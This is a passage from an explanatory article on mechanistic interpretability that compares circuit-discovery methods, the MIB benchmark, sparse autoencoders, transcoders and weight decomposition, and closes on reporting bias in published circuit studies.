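Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and much more faithful on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. On that task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low. EAP-IG scored that edge highly.

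Exact patching still did better on the Mary-and-John task. Its circuits soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and from EAP-IG with the logit difference levelled off at about 0.6. Averaging over a path therefore fixes EAP's clearest failure, but the estimates are still not exact.

### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately, although removing several edges together may have a different effect. Learned masks let the edges influence one another's scores during the search. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a number *z* between 0 and 1 and passes on a mixture of its two activations:

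*z* × clean activation + (1 − *z*) × corrupted activation

Gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train networks, then adjusts all the *z* values at once while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective keeps the output close to the full model's while reducing the number of edges. At the end, the method rounds each *z* to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit.

On a version of the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the next-best method's faithfulness while using 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues measured this on held-out sentences, whereas earlier work had often tested circuits on the same sentences it used to find them.

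They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights and 3.88 million edges. The model had to evaluate logical expressions, with either written instructions or worked examples in the prompt. Each search kept about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,600, and the resulting circuits matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges. No one could trace millions of edges by hand, so this is the clearest example of the practical advantage supporters claim.

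Each run of Edge Pruning aims at one circuit size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, instead learn a ranking from which a researcher can cut circuits of any size. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random budget *k*, the number of components to keep.
2. Convert the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*.
3. Run the model with each component partly patched. The higher a component's weight, the more of its own activation it keeps.
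4. Adjust the scores so that the model would do better on the task.

With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so the larger circuits contain the smaller ones.

Arora and colleagues present automation as having a general advantage, because once a researcher specifies an objective, the same procedure applies to any model and task that gradient descent can handle. When they compared component rankings, their method and the weaker gradient methods largely agreed on attention heads but disagreed on MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their main experiments.

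### A common benchmark

With so many methods, researchers needed a common test, so Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its circuit track uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. The team chose the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because hardly anyone had.

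Developers find circuits using public training data and submit them for evaluation on a private test set. For the Mary-and-John task, the private set contains names and objects that are not in the public data. The benchmark fixes the corrupted version of every prompt so that every method is tested on the same contrast.

Mueller and colleagues also wanted to compare methods without depending on one threshold. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Two measures summarise the resulting curve, with *f*(*k*) for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share *k* of the edges:

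CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*, where higher is better

CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, where 0 is best

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size below the full model, which always scores 1, and another's have 1.5. The first method gets a CPR of 0.8 and a CMD of 0.2, and the second gets a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. The second does better on CPR because its circuits exceed the full model's performance, while the first does better on CMD because its circuits stay closer to that performance.

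In the first results, EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. The CMD scores below cover the three settings in which Mueller and colleagues could also afford to patch every edge exactly:

| Method | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 Small | Mary-and-John, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
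| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Exact patching was the best method in only one of the three, even though EAP and EAP-IG are approximations of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. They add that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

The best result of 2026 depends on the measure. Arora and colleagues report first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour would score about 1, so an average of 5.6 means the circuits preferred the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. But they criticise CPR because scores this far above 1 at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others, and because large circuits dominate the score.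 A random ranking gets about 0.25 from circuits with at least half of the components alone.

They therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method scored higher than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly lower for others.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of their newer method, which scores sets of components together, achieved a better CMD on the public test data than Arora and colleagues' released circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested RelP, a variant of the gradient method that changes how the backward pass treats certain operations. On Llama-3.1-8B, RelP had a better CMD than the benchmark's original methods on three tasks and came second on the other two.

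*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding harmful components, because including them in a circuit lowers faithfulness and so worsens the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that help performance, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including any undesirable behaviour.

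### Hand-found circuits as the yardstick

Before this benchmark, developers often graded a search by comparing its circuit with one that people had found by hand. They treated the hand-found edges as correct and, at each threshold, counted how many of them the search recovered and how many other edges it included. The area under the resulting curve, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for random guessing.

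This weakens the claim that automatic search is less biased. If the researchers overlooked an edge, a search that finds it scores worse than one that misses it. The choice of tasks adds to the bias, because hand-found circuits exist only for behaviours that people managed to trace. Syed and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Conmy and colleagues warn that their reference circuits, such as the one with 1,041 edges for the Mary-and-John task, probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

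The Greater-Than result has the same limitation. It is good evidence that ACDC adds few spurious edges, since people had already found all 68. But if Hanna, Liu and Variengien missed part of the mechanism, ACDC missed it too, and the comparison could not show this.

Comparing results with known circuits may also have influenced how developers used their methods. Conmy and colleagues found that on several tasks ACDC matched the known circuit well only with a particular metric and kind of corrupted prompt. Researchers studying a behaviour that nobody has traced have no known circuit to show which settings work.

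Developers can do without hand-found circuits by measuring faithfulness, which compares a circuit with the model itself. Hanna and colleagues argue that measuring overlap with another circuit cannot replace this comparison. They studied the circuits for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and for naming a category ("diamonds, and other"). The two circuits' components overlapped by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap score cannot predict both results, because some shared edges matter much more than others.

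Conmy and colleagues added another check that needs no reference circuit. They scrambled a model's attention weights so that it should no longer be able to do the task, then ran the searches again. Subnetwork Probing, an older learned-mask method, still found circuits that seemed to perform the task to some extent, which Atkinson and Prakash also point out. ACDC did not find such circuits.

Faithfulness can be measured without a human reference, but Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits may reach the same score. The score also depends on the dataset. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that a faithful circuit can combine two separate mechanisms.

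### Networks with a known circuit

A stricter test uses networks whose circuits are known because the developers built them in. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program reverses a list, and another calculates the proportion of letters so far that are "x". Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC also did so when it replaced activations with zeros, but it performed poorly when it replaced them with values from a corrupted prompt.

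Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, most of them taken from compiled programs. On these models, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than Subnetwork Probing did, and its results did not differ from EAP-IG's by a statistically significant amount. But Atkinson and Prakash, in their reading of Conmy and colleagues' results, give ACDC an overall AUC of 0.596 and Subnetwork Probing 0.692. Most of the tasks in Conmy and colleagues' tests used hand-found circuits as the reference. The experiments differ in other ways too, so the reversal does not prove that the hand-found circuits were at fault, but it shows that a method's rank on one kind of test may not carry over to another.

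Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model to perform the Mary-and-John task through a known circuit and included it in their benchmark. A variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs had the highest AUC, 0.81, and ordinary EAP had 0.73. Exact patching of each edge scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, even though it had the best CMD for the same task in GPT-2 Small.

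These tests are fairer than a comparison with hand-found circuits, but much easier than the real problem. *InterpBench* acknowledges that its models are very small and contain one algorithm each, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. It therefore treats the test as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on the most capable ones. People also designed the circuits in all these networks, so a high score shows that a search can recover a mechanism a programmer would write, but a trained model may solve the same task in a way that no programmer would.

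## The case for learning the components from the model itself

ACDC and its successors rank attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them. Engineers defined these units when they designed the architecture, and nothing in training forces each unit to have a single function. If a head has ten unrelated functions, an exhaustive search can show that it matters for a task, but researchers may still be unable to describe what it does in that task.

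Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, find that a search over heads or neurons needs no theory of the model but returns units with mixed roles, while a probe picks out a cleaner concept, but only one that somebody thought of beforehand. They therefore use an algorithm that learns the units from the model's own activations.

The usual explanation for mixed roles is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts that rarely occur together. It can give them three directions at equal angles: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them. A researcher who studies either neuron alone will find a mixture, even though each concept has its own direction.

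### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from stored activations. It rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + ε

Each *v* is a learned direction of length 1, each *f* is the strength of that feature on this input (zero or more), *b* is a constant vector, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training minimises:

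loss = ‖ε‖² + λ Σ *f*

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose the SAE has learned A, B and C, *b* is zero, λ is 0.2, and the activation is (1, 0.1). Combining A at strength 1.06 with B at 0.12 reproduces the activation exactly, with a loss of about 0.23. Using only A, at strength 0.9, leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1), but the loss is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. Training therefore favours using A alone, despite the error.

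Researchers set the dictionary size, sparsity penalty and training text for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but they don't specify the concepts in advance. The features it learns then become the candidates for a search.

The leftover error can matter more than its size suggests. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million weights. The features captured 85% to 96% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer. But replacing the stream after a single layer with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58. A rise of 0.58 corresponds to a probability about 44% lower for the correct next token.

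A dictionary can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found correlations with sentiment in a random BERT model, and it lists SAEs among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A likely reason is that even a random network gives similar texts similar activations, so an SAE can pick up patterns that come from the text. Readable features are therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. The evidence is stronger if changing a trained model's features changes its behaviour as predicted.

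### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They treated each feature, and each SAE's error, as a component of the model. Because they included the errors, the rewritten model still gave exactly the original outputs. They estimated each component's effect with averaged gradients, as in EAP-IG, and kept the components whose effects were above a threshold. They scored the edges between these components in a similar way.

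"Sparse Feature Circuits" mainly studied subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The girl that the teacher sees", the next verb should be "has", not "have". About 100 learned components explained most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. When the circuits were built from neurons instead, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma.

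The comparison favors the features, because an error component is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested circuits without the errors. Removing the residual stream errors severely limited performance, while removing those in the attention layers and MLP blocks did less damage. The team also excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, because early components respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* disputes the broader claim, arguing that circuits of neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of features.

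A circuit small enough to read also explains less of the model's behaviour. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues studied a Pythia circuit of 86 components with a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and a third group promotes the matching verb.

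They obtained stronger evidence from classifiers that had learned to rely on gender. They trained these classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. They then examined the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. For Gemma, they removed 43 of 46. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the gender columns.

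| Method | Profession, Pythia (%) | Gender, Pythia (%) | Profession, Gemma (%) | Gender, Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Remove random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Use 20 hand-chosen keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 50.1 |
| Remove features judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| Remove them, then retrain | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
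| Train on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

Removing the chosen features and retraining the final layer on the same biased data worked as well as training on balanced data. Removing random features had no effect, so the labels must have captured something about what the features do. The keyword method, which compares each biography with words such as "hospital" and "tenure", also did well, but someone must list the relevant concepts in advance. A person reading the circuit can notice gender without having suspected it, though they still have to decide which features are irrelevant.

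### Finding the behaviours too

In those experiments, Marks and colleagues chose the tasks. They also built a version in which an algorithm finds the behaviours:

1. Run Pythia-70M on a large collection of text and keep the tokens that it predicts correctly and confidently, with a probability above about 90% or 74% depending on the experiment. Drop those that it could have copied from earlier in the same text.
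2. Describe each prediction by a vector that records the model's internal state, such as its feature activations or the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights.
3. Group similar vectors with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find a feature circuit for each group. There is no corrupted prompt, so the search estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero.

This produced thousands of circuits. One group contained sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3, Step", where the next token is a number. The circuit for this group contained two mechanisms, although the behaviour looked like a single one. Some features produce the next item of almost any sequence, while others detect a specific repeated pattern, such as the same word followed by "3". A second group, in which the next word was "to", also combined two mechanisms.

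The procedure found both behaviours without a researcher specifying them, whereas ACDC requires the researcher to choose which behaviour to study. However, its first step excludes every case the model predicts incorrectly or with low confidence, and those may be the cases a safety researcher most wants to understand. Marks and colleagues also consider how to evaluate these groups and circuits an open problem. They published an interface for browsing all of them, but the circuits there have no labels.

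### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how an MLP block turns input features into output features. A transcoder is a similar network that takes the block's input and learns to predict its output, also using few active features. Researchers can then trace the computation from feature to feature by using the transcoder in place of the block.

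Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a whole language model. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With *x*(ℓ) for the stream at layer ℓ, *y*(ℓ) for the true MLP output, E for the matrices that read and D for those that write, the equations are:

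feature strengths: *a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

predicted output: *ŷ*(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

loss = Σ ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* ‖Dᵢ‖ *a*ᵢ)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the penalty, *c* is a constant and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the overall size of what feature *i* writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making a strongly active feature even stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The simple SAE penalty keeps growing with strength, which is why feature A ended up at 0.9 in the earlier example.

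Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block with the transcoder's prediction and called the result the replacement model. Their largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

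Because half the answers differ, they instead analyse a local replacement model built for each prompt. It adds back the transcoder's errors and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. Its outputs match the original model's exactly only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

An attribution graph shows how the features in the local model affect one another and the output. With the attention patterns fixed, the value of an edge is the strength of the earlier feature times the weight of its connection to the later one. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.0 to the later feature's input. The errors are nodes with no incoming edges, so their effects remain unexplained.

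A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the components and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of components and tens of thousands of edges may still remain, so researchers read the features, group similar ones by hand, and draw a diagram of the groups.

In one example, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The diagram shows three paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to a group of features that promote that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". The diagram is simple partly because the researchers decided which features belonged together.

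Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The effects generally matched the predictions in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

Because an attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, it shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does, and this check cannot explain that either. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, which an attribution graph could not show. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention.

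In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples therefore come from the more successful cases, and the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for making such graphs on open models, also says that they only partially reveal a model's steps.

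### Splitting the weights

A transcoder is a different kind of network from the one it imitates, and it may reach the same output by different means. It also gives no direct guide to which weights a researcher should change. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make both objections and propose to split the weights themselves. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

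W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it reads its input along one direction, V, and writes its output along one direction, U. For example, if V = (1, −1) and U = (2, 0), then for the input (3, 1) the piece reads 3 − 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (2, 0) = (4, 0). A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can represent concepts in superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces leave out.

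There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues choose among them by demanding four properties:

| Property | What it demands | How training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-faithful | The pieces add up to the original weights | Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps Δ small |
| Minimal | Each input needs as few pieces as possible | A penalty on the importance of every piece |
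| Mechanistically faithful | Removing any combination of unimportant pieces leaves the output unchanged | Random ablations and ablations chosen to do the most damage |
| Simple | Each piece contains as little machinery as possible | The rank-one form, and an extra penalty on pieces that many inputs need |

A separate network predicts the importance *g* of every piece at every token, from 0 to 1. Training then runs the model with each piece scaled by a mask:

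*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) *r*, with *r* between 0 and 1

A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0.2 can have any strength from 0.2 to 1, depending on *r*. The output should stay close to the original whatever the values of *r*, so training penalises the KL divergence between the two. Trying every combination is impossible, so training draws some values of *r* at random and uses gradient ascent to search for others that change the output most.

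The damaging combinations matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises the logit for "Mary" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only removes all the unneeded pieces together could treat both as unimportant. The adversarial search will find that removing just one moves the logit by 5, so training has to treat both as important.

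In a more extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, someone could invent a separate component for each training text, adjust it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark it as unimportant on every other text. The result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model, yet it would pass a test that removes all the unimportant components at once. It would fail if some of them stayed on, because they would interfere with the output.

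The simplicity penalty addresses a different failure, in which one piece does two unrelated jobs. The penalty is proportional to N log₂(1 + N) for a piece that is fully important at N tokens in a batch. A piece that does two jobs, each at three tokens, scores 6 × log₂ 7 = 16.8. Two pieces that do one job each together score 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12, so training favours splitting the jobs between two pieces.

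### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average of 205 had any importance at a given token. The table shows how well the model predicts new text with different sets of pieces and without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

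| Pieces used | Loss | Training compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

With only the components that count as important, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Parameter decomposition therefore leaves part of the model unexplained, as SAEs do.

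Its resistance to damaging ablations is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of unimportant pieces to remove, the divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and to 40.2 after 320, which means the output had collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring total resistance would be too strict, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise from parts that have no real function on a given input. But they don't know how much resistance is enough.

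The decomposition provides evidence that heads can be the wrong units. Head 1 in layer 1 looks like a typical previous-token head, similar to those in the Mary-and-John circuit, but VPD attributed the behaviour to one query piece and one key piece that span several heads. Removing their interaction from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it. A researcher who studied only the most obvious head would have found only part of the mechanism.

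Bushnaq and colleagues also traced the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of pieces that predicts "her" when all the other pieces are off, much as learned-mask methods do with edges. With only six pieces on, the probability rose to 0.895. These six form two paths, one that carries forward the information that "princess" is female and one that detects the verb. But when an adversarial search partly switched other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

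A search that included such ablations kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces can produce the answer but leave out most of the computation, including whatever suppresses other answers. They expect the same problem in any method that finds circuits using masks without adversarial tests, which would include Edge Pruning. However, they did not try to explain the full graph of 150 pieces, so the circuit is more complete but nobody has yet understood it.

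### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP blocks at once. At first, VPD raised the model's loss less for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on the output of each layer. When they also trained the transcoders on the final output, VPD no longer did better.

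The transcoders were more fragile, though. With all four blocks replaced, a transcoder can receive either clean activations from the original model or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders with a separate dictionary for each layer:

| Method | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
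| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A faithful copy of each MLP block should work in both settings. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the blocks. On this evidence, transcoders can give a better approximation than VPD under the conditions they were trained in, but VPD's approximation is more dependable when conditions change.

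The researcher's choice of dictionary size affects which units exist in a transcoder, because a larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the per-layer transcoders, 57% of the features from a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000. By contrast, when Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of pieces in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest version had several matches in the largest. Although the count was stable, separate training runs of VPD agreed only partly on the pieces they found.

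### Grouping and labelling by machine

A mechanism can involve several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also automated the step of grouping the pieces, which Ameisen and colleagues did by hand for features. Their algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and merges pairs, aiming for the shortest total description:

cost = Σ *s* (log₂ *k* + α*n*)

Here *s* is the number of tokens at which a group is important, *k* is the number of groups, *n* is the number of pieces in the group, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes large groups. Suppose two pieces are each important at 100 tokens, in a model with 1,024 groups. If they are always important together, the formula gives 200 × (10 + α) for separate groups and about 100 × (10 + 2α) for a merged group, which is lower by about 1,000. If they are never important together, merging them raises the total by about 200α.

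The algorithm only compares pieces at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that work across several positions, such as induction heads. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because most single pieces were already readable. So far, this shows that software can group the pieces, but not that its groups are as useful as the ones people make.

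Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, wrote the labels. For each of 10,000 pieces, it received up to 30 text passages in which the piece was important and statistics on the tokens involved, then returned a label of about eight words. No team could easily label that many pieces by hand. But some labels were wrong. Two query pieces respond mainly to tokens right after the start of a text, and their labels did not mention this.

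People make systematic mistakes too. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe neurons and features and rate their interpretability from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random features 52.8, and the features with the largest effects on the biography task 81.5. The raters often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary between people and between tasks.

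An intruder test can check readability without relying on the labels. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several passages that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The test shows that the passages have something in common, but not what the piece does with them.

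Editing the model tests a component's role more directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and changed its write direction so that the model would complete them as ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. Fine-tuning on 947 examples was more effective for the same amount of side effects. Fine-tuning on 10 examples did better on nearby text but worse on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, since this model happened to have a few components specialised for emoticons.

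The main obstacle to wider use is scale. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas VPD's largest published target is the 67-million-weight model. Based on its reported dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need a larger importance network, and suggest saving computation by decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of data. But a researcher would then again have to choose in advance which behaviour to study.

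## Whether expert choice distorts the published picture

Most people learn what is inside neural networks from published studies. If researchers study or publish unusual cases, readers get a distorted picture even when every result is correct. Reporting bias is this gap between what the literature and the networks contain.

Expert choice can distort the published picture in three ways. Researchers may study the behaviours that are easy to study. They may publish the attempts that worked and drop the rest. They may also keep returning to components familiar from earlier papers, because the datasets and software for them already exist.

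To see how these habits combine, suppose a model has 200 behaviours and researchers try to trace the 40 that look simplest. They find a clean circuit for 6 and publish only those. The published success rate is then 100%, while the rate among the behaviours they tried is 6 out of 40, or 15%. If they could have explained only 4 of the other 160, which are harder, the rate for the whole model would be 10 out of 200, or 5%.

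Publishing the 34 failures would lower the published success rate from 100% to 15%, but not to 5%, because nobody tried the hard behaviours. If ten more papers refined the six known circuits, there would be 16 successful papers, but they would still cover only 3% of what the model does.

### Streetlights and hand-picked examples

Sharkey and colleagues call the preference for easy tasks "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. They write that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, citing the Mary-and-John study as an example. In their view, this gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task. They add that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

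What a person defines as one task may also be several tasks for the model. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that performance varies widely between prompts of the same task, so a circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on individual prompts. They suggest learning the division into tasks from the model instead.

Researchers also select what to report within each study. Working out what a component does usually takes several rounds of guessing and testing, but Sharkey and colleagues note in their review that papers rarely show these rounds and present only the final description. Readers therefore can't tell how many explanations the researchers tried. Sharkey and colleagues also complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that few evaluate their methods on tasks they did not cherry-pick.

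*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly finds that current research covers only toy models or small fragments of larger networks, and warns that some explanations may reflect a story people have imposed on the model.

Critics of hand-picked examples also point to uncounted tests. Some groups of neurons in a large network will look like a tidy mechanism by chance, so a researcher who picks one out and explains it has only an untested hypothesis. Critics also worry that if papers rely on examples to make their argument, developers will favour methods that do well in the best case over methods that do well in the average or worst case. If a person can easily guess how a task might be solved, the task is a poor test of methods that have to explain solutions nobody could guess.

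Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, worked out how much selection can distort a comparison between two machine learning algorithms. Suppose the new algorithm is no better than the old one, and each dataset has a chance α of showing a significant improvement by luck. If a researcher can choose among N datasets, the chance that at least one of them shows an improvement is:

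1 − (1 − α)^N

If a useless algorithm is tested on 20 independent datasets at a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant result. Asking for results on more datasets does not solve the problem. Komiyama and Maehara prove that when the collection is large, someone can still make a useless algorithm appear significantly better by reporting only the datasets where it looks better, even if they report nearly half of the total. In a test with 66 real datasets, selecting which ones to report let them claim that the weaker of two standard methods was the stronger.

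In their mathematical model, the researcher selects results on purpose, but honestly setting aside unpromising cases produces the same distortion. The formula also applies to choosing among behaviours, prompts or attention heads, as long as the results are independent.

The statements from Sharkey and colleagues and from *Unboxing the Black Box* are expert judgements, not measurements of the bias. Measuring it would require counting the tasks and models that published circuits cover, as well as abandoned attempts, which leave few public traces.

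The interpretability ratings that Marks and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how large the effect of selection can be. The most influential features scored 81.5, and random ones scored 52.8. If the researchers had published only the first score, readers would have thought the dictionary much more interpretable than it is.

### The defence of simple cases

Other sciences also began with convenient subjects. Biologists learned a great deal from model organisms such as fruit flies, mice and the bacterium *E. coli*, then applied the knowledge and tools to other species. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers agree on model organisms too. Good candidates would be open and representative of other systems, take little compute to run, and have a training process that others can repeat. GPT-2 meets only some of these criteria.

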